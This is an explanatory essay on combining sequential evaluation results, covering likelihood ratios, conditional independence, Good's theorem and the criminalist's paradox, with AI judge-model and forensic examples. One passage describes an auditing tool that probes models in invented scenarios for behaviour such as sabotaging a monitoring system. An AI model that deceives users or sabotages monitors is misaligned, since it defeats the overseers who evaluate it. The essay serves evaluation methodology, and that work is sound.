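# Combining AI Evaluation Results When Earlier Tests Inform Later Ones

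## Tests, readings and reports: how one test can inform another

Developers and regulators seldom rely on a single test to decide whether an AI system is safe to use. They run several evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it tends to behave, and combine the results into a verdict, for instance that a model deceives its users under pressure. Doctors do the same with blood tests and scans, and forensic scientists with fingerprints and DNA. The tests often come one after another, and whoever runs a later one may know the earlier results. Knowing them can make an unclear result easier to interpret, but it can also carry a mistake from one test into the next, where a decision-maker may take it for confirmation. Most of the tools for analyzing this problem come from statistics, forensic science and epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and evidence). More recently, researchers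 have run experiments on AI systems that grade other AI systems.

### What a test result is worth

A *hypothesis* is the claim being tested, here that a model has a certain fault. In the simplest case, a test result is either positive (fault) or negative (no fault). A test's *sensitivity* is the share of models with the fault that test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of models without the fault that test negative.

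Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give the probability that a model with a positive result has the fault, because that also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that 100 models out of 1,000 have the fault. The test detects 90 of the 100 faulty models but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only half of its positive results are correct, compared with 810 of its 820 negative results. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, argues that philosophers who call a process reliable when it yields many more true beliefs than false ones have conflated four quantities: sensitivity, specificity, and the probabilities that a positive and a negative result are correct. He also argues that different aims call for different quantities. A buyer who wants to be sure that one painting is a Picasso needs trustworthy positives,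 while one who wants every Picasso on the market also needs high sensitivity. Here, *reliability* means the probability that a verdict is correct, counting positive and negative verdicts together, which is 90% for the test above.

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive result it is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.9/0.1 = 9. For a negative result it is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The ratio is convenient because Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes a single multiplication once one works in odds (the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it):

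odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio of the result

If one model in ten is faulty, the odds that a model is faulty are 1 to 9 before the test. A positive result multiplies those odds by 9, which makes them even. A model that tests positive is therefore faulty half the time, as in the count above.

All this concerns the *reading*, which is what a test shows by itself, before the tester takes any other result into account. The tester then passes on a *report*, which can differ from the reading. For example, an examiner whose own probing of a model leans slightly towards "no fault" (a negative reading) may still report a fault (a positive report) because a colleague found one last week. The decision-maker usually sees only the report. A test is *blind* if the tester did not know the earlier results when interpreting it, and *informed* if the tester did. The *combined assessment*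 is the conclusion the decision-maker draws from all the reports.

### Two tests of one model

In this example, a model has a fault with probability 0.5. Test A is right 90% of the time whether or not the fault is there, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Test B is right 70% of the time in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Each tester reports their own test's reading without knowing the other's result.

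One can multiply the two ratios if the results are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once one knows whether the fault is there, knowing A's result doesn't help predict B's. This differs from plain independence. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, explain the difference with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is at home with probability 0.6 after six in the evening and 0.2 before. The dog barks with probability 0.1 when she is in and 0.6 when she is out. The dog therefore barks less in the evening, but only because Carol is more often home then. For someone who already knows whether she is home, knowing the hour doesn't help predict whether the dog will bark. Knowing only that it is evening, or only that the dog is silent, makes it 60% likely that she is home, and knowing both makes it 77% likely.

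Tests A and B are related to the fault in the same way. They agree in 66% of cases, compared with 50% for two unrelated coin tosses. They agree more often than chance only because both track the fault, so agreement above chance is not by itself a sign that one test's result influenced the other's. The counts for 1,000 such models are as follows.

| Results | Models with the fault | Models without it | Better-supported verdict | How often it is right |
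|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B positive | 315 | 15 | fault | 95.5% |
| A positive, B negative | 135 | 35 | fault | 79.4% |
| A negative, B positive | 35 | 135 | no fault | 79.4% |
| A negative, B negative | 15 | 315 | no fault | 95.5% |

Working in odds gives the same figures. Starting from even odds, two positive results give odds of 9 × 7/3 = 21, which is a probability of 21/22. If A is positive and B is negative, the odds are 9 × 3/7 = 27/7, which is a 79.4% probability that A is right, so B is too weak to overturn A.

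When conditional independence fails, the multiplication is no longer valid, because the accuracy of B, the second test, depends on the first test's result. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that the second test's sensitivity after a positive first test then differs from its sensitivity after a negative one. If the tests tend to agree for reasons other than the disease, the second detects a larger share of the cases that the first detected than of those it missed.

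### Shaping the reading, or choosing the test

An earlier result can affect how a tester interprets a later test, or determine which test the tester runs. Guidelines for diagnostic studies already address both. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for dentists who treat the inside of teeth, tell authors to state what other information the people performing and reading a test had, because it may influence the procedure or the interpretation. They add that some tests cannot be read properly without that information.

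The AI example for interpretation is a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judge models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes the prompt included a note that, for example, described the text as a revision on its second attempt and gave its earlier score as 2.7. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it held no information about the text. With the note, average scores still fell for seven of the eight judges, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and by almost nothing for some others. Because the note also included other details, the earlier score alone may not have caused the fall. The experiment shows that a judge's report can move away from its reading, but it doesn't show that this always does harm, since real earlier scores usually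 do hold information.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, uses earlier results to guide the choice of test. An auditor model receives a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will sabotage a monitoring system", then invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. It follows up promising answers, drops lines that lead nowhere, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. Each probe is an *adaptively chosen test*, meaning that earlier results led the auditor to run it or to design it in a particular way. A separate judge model scores the finished transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

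Earlier results can affect which tests are run, how they are read, or both. A laboratory may run a fixed set of tests but let every tester see the previous results, or it may choose each test based on the previous result but give it to a reader who hasn't seen that result. In the second arrangement, the reader may still work out the earlier result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a strategy for latent tuberculosis in which only patients with a positive skin test have a second test. A technician who knows the protocol can infer the skin result from the arrival of the sample, even if nobody has written it on the form.

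### Three things people mean by "independent"

An evaluator who calls two tests independent may mean that neither tester used the other's result, that the results are conditionally independent, or that the tests share no cause of failure. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Blind testers can still make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal from probabilistic dependence and imagine jurors who do not influence each other but are all more lenient on sunny days. Even if we know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more likely that the day is sunny, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too. AI judges can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers separately classify 1,000 sentence pairs. All nine were wrong on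 51 pairs, whereas if their errors were independent we would expect fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate its judges' shared errors.

Tests with nothing in common can become dependent through their testers. Suppose test A grades transcripts, test B examines a model's internal activity, and nothing that causes errors in one causes errors in the other. B's reading is right 70% of the time, whether or not A is right. If B's tester sees A's verdict and adopts it in a random half of cases, B's report is right 85% of the time when A is right and 35% of the time when A is wrong. The reports are now dependent, although the readings are still independent.

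The remaining case, conditional independence without the other two, requires a contrived example. Suppose A and B share a cause of failure, so that B's reading is right 72% of the time when A is right but only 50% when A is wrong (still 70% overall). B's tester knows about the overlap and looks at A's verdict. Whenever her reading agrees with it, she reverses the reading with probability 2/11. Her reports are now right 59% of the time whether A was right or wrong, so they are conditionally independent of A's. Nobody would want a test run this way, since it loses 11 percentage points of accuracy. But the example shows that conditional independence is a fact about how results are statistically related, and one cannot infer from it how they were produced.

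The three have one dependable connection. According to the common cause principle, which Dietrich and Spiekermann take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, things that do not affect each other are independent once one fixes all their common causes. So if neither tester used the other's result, and the presence or absence of the fault is the only thing that acts on both tests, the tests are conditionally independent. "Cause of failure" has to be broad enough here to include a fault so subtle that both methods miss it, even though neither has malfunctioned. Kohli checked how much of the judges' common error came from hard items in this sense, measuring difficulty by disagreement among human annotators. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items, so most of the overlap had some other source.

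### Accurate reports, accurate assessments and calibration

Three further quantities are easy to confuse: the reliability of one report, the reliability of the combined assessment, and *calibration*, the match between confidence and success. A decision-maker is well calibrated if the verdicts she holds with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

In the example with tests A and B, A alone gives the right verdict for 900 of the 1,000 models. Adding B leaves that number unchanged because B never overturns A, but it separates A's verdicts into 660 that warrant 95.5% confidence and 340 that warrant 79.4%. This matters to a developer who releases a model only above 95% confidence and orders more tests below it. Someone who ignored B and assigned 90% confidence to every verdict would be equally well calibrated but could not tell the two groups apart.

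If the tests again share a cause of failure and B's tester reports her readings as they are, A is still right 90% of the time, B 70%, and the combined verdict 90%. But agreeing results are now right in 92.9% of cases, and A's verdict in a conflict is right in 83.3%. A decision-maker who still multiplies 9 by 7/3 is therefore overconfident when the tests agree and underconfident when they conflict. She would not discover this by checking the accuracy of each test and of her own verdicts. If B's tester also starts to borrow from A, the reliabilities change too, and B's reports can improve while the combined assessment gets worse, a result known as the criminalist's paradox.

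On one set of sentence pairs, the best single judge in Kohli's panel of nine was right 84.2% of the time and the majority only 77.7%, so one report was more reliable than the combined assessment. On another set, the nine judges were unanimous 319 times and right in 90.9% of those cases. If they had voted independently, the expected figure would have been 99.99%. "Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that most divided the annotators, which will have lowered the accuracy figures. This selection does less to explain the gap between 90.9% and 99.99%, because the calculation behind the higher figure already allowed for each judge's error rate on those items.

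## The requirement to use all the evidence

The best of Kohli's nine judges beat the majority on one set of items, but the other eight votes may still have had some value. A majority vote weights every judge equally, and someone who knew how accurate each judge was, and how their errors overlapped, could have given some votes little or no weight. Epistemologists usually hold that extra evidence does no harm, on average, to a person who weighs it correctly. A related rule in philosophy, the *requirement of total evidence*, is that one should judge a hypothesis on all the relevant evidence one has. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in support of this rule.

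### What the requirement says

Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, states the rule in terms of conditional probability. A person should assign to a hypothesis H the probability P(H | E), the probability of H given E, where E is all the relevant evidence available to that person. Evidence is irrelevant only if adding it would not change the probability of H. In Schurz's example, the chance of rain tomorrow in a sunny region is 20%, but it is 95% given that the barometer has just fallen. Both figures are correct, but under the requirement, anyone who has seen the barometer should use the 95%.

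The requirement applies to probabilities because new evidence can raise or lower them. Deductive arguments don't need it, since a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. In the running example, the model is 90% likely to be sound given a pass from test A (a negative result, meaning "no fault"), but 79.4% likely given a pass from A and a fail from B. A developer who has both results and quotes only the 90% has calculated correctly but broken the requirement.

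The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), credited the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli with the maxim that we must take into account all the information we have. *The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Keynes then asked whether we also need a further maxim, to get all the information we can. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took up Bernoulli's maxim in *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947). He placed it in the methodology of induction, the rules for applying inductive logic to real questions, rather than in inductive logic itself. He later complained that many writers left out much of what they knew as though it were irrelevant, when strict irrelevance is rare.

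Carnap's requirement is to use all the evidence one has, which is different from a demand to gather more. A developer who ignores a result from B that is already on file breaks the requirement. But it does not oblige a developer to run B, which may cost more than it is worth.

The reason to obey the requirement is less obvious. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes argued that it follows from the laws of probability alone. If someone is certain that the barometer has fallen, she is consistent only if her probability of rain equals her probability of rain given a fall. Schurz finds this insufficient. People estimate probabilities by recalling a few relevant facts, and they can be consistent without recalling more. A person who dislikes the forecast could also restore consistency by becoming less sure that the barometer fell. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised the related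 question of why anyone should make new observations if the probability of a hypothesis on today's evidence is already correct. Good answered in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that people who ignore free evidence can expect to make worse decisions, or at best equally good ones.

### Good's theorem in a release decision

Suppose that releasing a sound model is worth +1 to the developer, releasing a faulty one is worth −15, and holding a model back is worth 0. If p is the probability that a model is sound, releasing it has an expected value of p − 15(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 15/16, or 93.75%. With no test, p is 50% and the expected value of releasing is −7. After a pass from A, p is 90% and the expected value is still negative, at −0.6. The developer therefore holds back every model whatever the result of A, so A has no value on its own.

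With B added, and with the two tests conditionally independent, 1,000 models fall into four groups.

| Results | Sound | Faulty | Value of releasing the group | Better choice | Value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass, B pass | 315 | 15 | +90 | release | +90 |
| A pass, B fail | 135 | 35 | −390 | hold | 0 |
| A fail, B pass | 35 | 135 | −1,990 | hold | 0 |
| A fail, B fail | 15 | 315 | −4,710 | hold | 0 |
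| All models | 500 | 500 | −7,000 | | +90 |

Good's argument starts from the fact that sorting the models into groups doesn't change the value of a fixed policy. Releasing all 1,000 is still worth −7,000, or −7 per model, and holding them all is still worth 0. But a developer who knows which group a model is in can choose separately for each group. This can't do worse than the best fixed policy, because she can make the same choice for every group. Here she releases only the 330 models with two passes and gains 90, or 0.09 per model averaged over all 1,000, compared with 0 for the best fixed policy, which is to hold every model.

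To state this generally, let u(a, h) be the value of action a if hypothesis h is true. For each possible result e, define

f(a, e) = the sum over all h of P(h) × P(e | h) × u(a, h)

This is the share of action a's expected value that comes from the cases where the result is e, like one entry in the table's fourth column divided by 1,000. The theorem is

the sum over e of [the largest f(a, e) for any a] ≥ the largest, for any a, of [the sum over e of f(a, e)]

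The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without seeing it. They are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, which is why A alone adds nothing. B adds something because it identifies a group of models in which the developer can be more than 93.75% confident.

The inequality holds for any payoffs. The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that Good's proof applied only to practical decisions, but Schurz replies that making a prediction is also an action, whose payoff is its accuracy score. However, the theorem concerns averages calculated before anyone knows the result. Fifteen of the 330 released models are faulty, and in those cases the developer would have been better off without B.

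### Expected error, weight of evidence and a murder trial

Horwich had an argument of his own, which Taroni and colleagues restate for lawyers and forensic scientists. It measures the error of a probability by its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false. Someone who assigns H the probability x expects to be off by 1 − x with probability x, and by x with probability 1 − x, so her expected error is 2x(1 − x). Evidence with two possible outcomes lowers it by

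2w(1 − w)(y − z)²

where w is the probability of one outcome, y is the probability of H after that outcome, and z is the probability of H after the other. None of these factors can be negative, so the expected error never rises. In the running example, test A lowers it from 0.5 to 0.18, and B lowers it a little further, to 0.168.

The *weight of evidence*, in Good's sense, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (Keynes used "weight" differently, for the amount of relevant evidence.) Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the weights of conditionally independent results add up. Good showed that the expected weight in favor of the true hypothesis is never negative, and he traced the result to a remark by Alan Turing. If a model is faulty, A has a 90% chance of adding ln 9, or 2.20, to the weight in favor of "fault" and a 10% chance of subtracting the same amount, for an average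 gain of 1.76. B adds another 0.34 on average.

The likelihood ratios themselves are less reassuring, because the expected ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. When A tests a faulty model, the ratio in favor of "no fault" averages 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. Most results give a ratio below 1, so the occasional misleading result must give one well above 1. Good admitted he found it disturbing that evidence could count so heavily against the truth.

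Taroni and colleagues apply these results to a trial in Venice. Someone had stabbed the victim to death at home, and a gold necklace was missing. Investigators found a broken necklace in a suspect's flat. A first test found no human cells on it, but months later a second laboratory obtained a full DNA profile matching the victim's, although nobody could rule out contamination in the laboratory. The court convicted the suspect and sentenced her to life in prison, and two higher courts upheld the sentence. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only the DNA match and left aside a fingermark in the victim's blood that wasn't the suspect's, shoe marks that fitted none of her shoes, and tests of her belongings that found no trace of the victim's blood. The investigators had already done these examinations, so the court could have considered the results with almost no extra work.

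In one of their illustrations, Taroni and colleagues use inputs that they make clear are invented. Guilt is 90% likely before anyone considers the fingermark, and the probability that the mark doesn't match the suspect is 0.1 if she is guilty and 0.9 if she is innocent. Comparing the mark lowers the expected error from 0.18 to 0.11, averaged over a match and a non-match. If the mark doesn't match, however, the probability of guilt falls from 90% to 50%, and the court's expected error rises to 0.5. The calculation supports a policy of considering fingermarks, but it can't show that considering this one would have brought this court closer to the truth.

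### What the theorem assumes

Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions, some of which are easy to violate in practice.

The requirement applies only when the evidence is free. B is worth 0.09 per model, so a developer should not run it if it costs 0.10 per model. Taroni and colleagues also allow for cost in criminal cases, where the defense could always ask for a comparison of more DNA markers in the hope of a mismatch. Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. If running B damaged the model, for instance, it would change the value of releasing the model, and the first part of Good's argument would fail.

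The decision-maker also needs the right likelihoods. Taroni and colleagues' version of the proof assumes that the new evidence is independent of the old, given the hypothesis. The theorem also holds without that assumption if the decision-maker uses the probability of the new result given both the hypothesis and the earlier results. In the earlier case where A and B share a cause of failure, 325 sound models and 25 faulty ones out of every 1,000 pass both tests, and releasing them is worth 325 − 375 = −50. A developer who knows about the overlap is 92.9% confident after two passes, holds the models and loses nothing. One who multiplies the likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent is 95.5% confident, releases the models and loses 0.05 per model tested, which leaves her worse off than if she had not used B.

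Even with the right likelihoods, she has to update by *conditioning*: her probability for H after seeing a result must equal the probability she previously gave to H on the supposition of that result. A pass from A should take her from 50% to 90%. If she overreacts and goes to 95%, she releases all 500 models that pass A, including 50 faulty ones, and loses 0.30 per model tested. With no test, she would have held every model. Someone who expects to overreact therefore has a good reason not to look at the result. The statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Taroni and colleagues quote, concluded from the theory that cost should be the only reason to exclude evidence from a trial. He pointed out that English law at the time did not let prosecutors use a defendant's bad character to make guilt more probable, though he allowed that his own argument might have overlooked something. It may have overlooked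 the possibility that jurors give a defendant's past more weight than it deserves.

Good's proof also assumes that the decision-maker has a single, precise probability for each hypothesis. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead. If she is cautious, she may choose the action whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) show in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that people who decide this way may pay to avoid free information.

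Suppose that 40 models in 1,000 are faulty, so that releasing one is worth 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. A free indicator lights up for exactly 500 of them, but the developer doesn't know whether it tends to light up for faulty models or sound ones. The lit group could contain anywhere from none to all 40 of the faulty models, so once she sees that the light is on, the chance of a fault could be anything from 0 to 8%. The same is true if she sees that it is off. At 8%, releasing is worth 0.92 − 1.20 = −0.28, so under the worst-case rule she holds the model either way and gives up the 0.36. If she had used a single probability of 4% in both cases, she would have ignored the light and released the model. It is reasonable to blame the worst-case rule rather than the evidence, since before looking she would have preferred a plan to release the model whatever the light showed.

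Finally, the argument assumes that one person holds the evidence, acts on it, and judges by her own probabilities whether it is worth having. In *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous* (1974), Good observed that a person's expected gain from looking is never negative by her own probabilities but may be negative by someone else's. For example, a colleague may know that a particular model is faulty but be unable to tell the developer. With A alone, the developer will hold the model. With both tests, the model has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% chance of passing twice, in which case the developer will release it at a loss of 15. The colleague therefore values B at −0.45 while the developer values it at +0.09, and both values are correct given what each person knows.

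In AI evaluation, the people who hold the evidence are often not the people who act on it. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that the requirement to use all the evidence fails in some such cases, because a forensic scientist who uses other examiners' results may become more reliable but less useful to the court.

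### Can evidence be too specific?

Another objection would apply even to a perfect reasoner working alone. Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, describes a lake that holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones. You put in a net that always catches one fish, and you catch a large one, which seems to be good evidence that the lake holds mostly large fish. But you also caught a particular fish, which you name Asha. According to Epstein, you were equally likely to catch Asha in either kind of lake, because the size of the other fish made no difference to whether she swam into your net. "I caught Asha" is more specific than "I caught a large fish", so if the requirement is to use the most specific description, your catch is not evidence about which kind of lake it is.

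Epstein would replace the requirement with a *predesignation requirement*, under which you assess the outcome of a chance process using only descriptions that were available before you observed it. Before the catch, you could have said what a large fish would show, but you had no way of thinking about Asha. Scientists already follow a similar rule for hypotheses, because someone who picks a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen can find apparent support where there is none. Epstein argues that choosing the description of the result afterwards, by contrast, hides real support.

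Two replies appeared in the same journal. Draper (*In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence*, 2020) argues that Epstein's examples are not real counterexamples on at least one very natural reading of the requirement. Barrett and Sober (*The Requirement of Total Evidence*, 2020) argue that Epstein misanalyzed the example they find most interesting.

The fish example, at least, seems to fail once you write out the total evidence, which is that you caught Asha and that Asha is large. Suppose the lake holds 1,000 fish, of which 80% are large on one hypothesis and 20% on the other. The chance of catching any given fish is 1 in 1,000 either way, but the chance that this fish is large is 0.8 on one hypothesis and 0.2 on the other. The probability of the whole result is therefore 0.0008 or 0.0002, and the likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for "I caught a large fish". Epstein gets a ratio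 of 1 by treating Asha's size as something you knew before the catch, when you learned it from the catch. The same goes for an auditor who draws one transcript at random from a model's logs and finds that the model lied in it. Adding the transcript's serial number to the report doesn't change the strength of the case against the model.

How the auditor obtained the transcript can change how strong the evidence is. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, points out that a person's total evidence often includes background information about how the evidence was collected. In an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, a net's mesh is too wide to hold small fish. Every fish caught will be large whatever the lake contains, so a large fish is no evidence that the lake has few small ones. Similarly, a pass is much weaker evidence if the testers were always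 going to repeat the test until the model passed and then report only the last result.

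## A second test that borrows from the first: the criminalist's paradox

How a result was produced also matters when the tester has seen other results. Some forensic scientists want to know as much as possible about a case before they compare fingerprints or interpret a DNA profile, because they expect the background to lead them to the right answer more often. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, conceded that it may well do so, but argued that they should work without it anyway. Examiners can make the court's verdict less accurate by making their own conclusions more accurate, a problem he called the *criminalist's paradox* (a criminalist is a forensic scientist).

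### A smudged print and a confession

Thompson's example is an examiner who compares a smudged, partial fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print. He sees several shared features and some discrepancies, and finds it hard to decide whether the prints match. Then he learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object the print came from, and he reports a match. Confessions are usually strong evidence, so he is more likely to be right than if he had ignored the confession.

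But the court will hear about the confession anyway. It needs a separate check from the examiner, but his report now partly repeats the confession. Jurors who don't know this will *double count* the confession, once when they hear it and again through the reported match. The fingerprint comparison is also less likely to expose a false confession.

The examiner will also report more false matches. Suppose an examiner who knows nothing about the case wrongly reports a match for 1 in 10,000 pairs of prints from different people. If hearing about a confession raises this rate to 2 in 10,000, and he detects true matches as often as before, the likelihood ratio of a reported match halves. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the ratio falls by 90%. He will probably detect more true matches too, but Thompson expects this to offset only part of the fall.

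Thompson thinks something similar happened to Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim identified him, and a DNA analyst reported that he could not be excluded as a contributor to a mixed sample. The jury heard what sounded like two separate pieces of evidence. But the victim knew about the DNA evidence when she testified, which seems to have strengthened a shaky identification. The analyst also knew about the identification before she ran the test, which may explain why she misread the results. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out.

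Forensic scientists sometimes reply that nobody would want a doctor to diagnose patients without knowing their history. Thompson answers that a doctor, like a jury, makes the final decision and should use all the available information. He compares the forensic scientist to the specialist who reads a scan for the doctor. In one study he cites, specialists who knew the clinical details had many more false positives.

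Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, describes how an examiner's conclusions could change without his noticing. His model assumes that examiners report an identification when two prints look similar enough to pass a threshold. He fitted it to a large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. At the threshold those examiners used, an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the ratio to about 250, and lowering it by nearly a full standard deviation cuts it to 38.7. An examiner who learns of other incriminating evidence may lower his threshold.

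### When B's tester copies A

An examiner can be right more often while his evidence becomes weaker. In the running example, suppose that the tester of B, the weaker test, knows A's verdict and wants to give whichever verdict is more likely to be correct. If her own reading agrees with A's verdict, she reports that verdict. If it conflicts, A is right 79.4% of the time, so she should still report A's verdict.

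A tester who obeys the requirement of total evidence and must answer "fault" or "no fault" will therefore repeat A's verdict every time. This raises her accuracy from 70% to 90% without requiring any skill. Jeff Kukucka, whom Sikorski and Gebharter quote, made the same point about an untrained person who always sees the DNA result before comparing fingerprints and then follows it. That person could be quite accurate, but Kukucka wrote that "it would be absurd to call this person a fingerprint expert".

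Of 1,000 models, 500 now pass both tests, of which 450 are sound and 50 are faulty. Two passes together have a likelihood ratio of 450/50 = 9, the same as a pass from A alone, and warrant 90% confidence that the model is sound. But a reader who knows that each tester is right 90% of the time, and assumes they worked independently, will compute a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, or 98.8% confidence. This exceeds the 93.75% required for release under the earlier payoffs, so the reader releases all 500 models, for a total payoff of 450 − (15 × 50) = −300, or −0.30 per model tested. A reader who still believes that B is right only 70% of the time computes a ratio of 21, or 95.5% confidence, and makes the same mistake.

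B's report is now stronger on its own, because its likelihood ratio has risen from 7/3 to 9. But for someone who already has A's result, the ratio has fallen from 7/3 to 1. Thompson's court is in this second position, since it knows about the confession. Someone who would see only B's report, and wanted it to be right as often as possible, would prefer B's tester to copy A.

### Double counting and the lost reading

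Copying causes two losses. With a blind B, the developer gains 0.09 per model tested. If the tester copies A and the developer knows it, she is correctly 90% confident after two passes, holds every model and gains 0. She therefore loses 0.09 even though she weighs the reports correctly. If she doesn't know about the copying, she loses another 0.30 by double counting.

She can avoid the double counting if someone tells her how B's tester worked, but she cannot recover the results B would have given if the tester hadn't seen A's. The tester reported a pass for all 500 models that passed A, so nobody can tell from the reports which 330 of them would also have passed B in a blind test.

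Double counting can also happen when no reading is lost. Suppose that B's tester combines A's result with her own reading and reports the probability that the model is sound, which is 95.5% if both favor "no fault" and 79.4% if only A does. A developer who relies on this figure alone gets the full benefit of both tests. If she instead treats it as B's separate contribution and multiplies in A's ratio of 9 again, she gets 99.5% for the first group and 97.2% for the second, and releases both.

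| What B's tester reports | What the developer does | Value per model tested |
|---|---|---|
| her own reading | combines it with A's result | +0.09 |
| A's verdict | recognizes it as a copy | 0 |
| A's verdict | treats it as independent of A | −0.30 |
| the probability given both tests | relies on it alone | +0.09 |
| the probability given both tests | combines it with A's result again | −0.30 |

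Occasional copying also does harm. If B's tester copies A's result in a random half of cases and otherwise reports her own reading, two passes warrant 92.2% confidence, just below what the developer needs. If the developer knows about the copying, she therefore holds every model and again gains nothing. If she treats the reports as independent, she loses about 0.11 per model tested.

A borrowed report can never be more useful than the tester's reading to a developer who has A's result and knows how B's tester works. Everything in the report comes from A's result, the reading and perhaps some chance. The developer already has A's result, so she could reconstruct the report if she had the reading. By Good's theorem, she can't expect to do worse with the reading than with the report.

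High agreement between tests may be a sign of copying. In the example, blind tests agree 66% of the time, while a tester who always copies agrees with A 100% of the time. According to Scientific American, a prominent firearm examiner testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years of practice he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. That could happen because examiners are almost never wrong or because second examiners defer to the first, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

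*The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) gives an example in which copying hides a disagreement. A DNA analyst reports that the DNA on a murder weapon isn't the suspect's. The fingerprint examiner's own comparison weakly suggests a match, but after hearing about the DNA result she reports "no match". The suspect is guilty, but the court hears two results in his favor and acquits him. If it had known that the tests disagreed, it might have asked for more evidence.

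Gebharter and Sikorski blame double counting for the acquittal. If the court had known that the examiner had followed the DNA result, it could have disregarded her report. But it still wouldn't have known that the fingerprints seemed to match, and knowing that might have made it look further.

The harm from copying depends on the stakes. If releasing a faulty model meant a loss of 3 instead of 15, the developer would need only 75% confidence to release. She would release every model that passed A, whatever B's reading was, so it would not matter whether B's tester copied.

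Thompson's 2023 article qualifies his original claim in a similar way. In his model, a court convicts only if an eyewitness identifies the suspect and a fingerprint comparison doesn't exclude him. If the comparison is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. The eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. When the fingerprint examiner lowers his thresholds for identification and exclusion by one standard deviation (from 3 to 2 for identification), the court convicts 74.4% of guilty suspects instead of 62.4%, and 6.3% of innocent ones instead of 1.6%. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites this model as proof that irrelevant context can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

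The model shows that, but it also shows that the overall result can improve. Thompson gives each correct verdict a value of +1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. If 10% of suspects are guilty, lowering the thresholds reduces the total value per 100 cases from 77 to 33. If 90% are guilty, it raises the total from 31 to 47, because the court convicts many more guilty people and there are few innocent ones to convict. These figures also apply to an examiner who lowers his thresholds only after hearing that the eyewitness has identified the suspect, since the court never convicts without that identification.

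So an examiner who borrows doesn't always make the court's decisions worse overall. Thompson still advises against borrowing, because examiners hear about the rest of the case mainly from police and prosecutors, who may give them a slanted account, and because innocent suspects are worse off even when borrowing improves the court's decisions overall. The court in his model also follows a fixed rule, but a real court that thought most suspects were guilty could convict more readily after an inconclusive comparison, without the examiner changing his thresholds.

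### The argument against the requirement of total evidence

Sikorski and Gebharter's counterexample involves a fingerprint examiner whose laboratory doesn't hide other results from its staff. The print is of poor quality, and the examiner knows that a DNA test on the fingerprint itself has implicated the suspect.

1. By the requirement of total evidence, an inference should rest on all the relevant evidence available.
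2. The examiner has the DNA result, and it is reliable evidence about who left the print.
3. It changes her assessment. The print alone doesn't support an identification, but the print and the DNA result together do.
4. So she should use the DNA result.
5. But she should not use it, because her conclusion would then depend on the DNA result and be less useful to the court.

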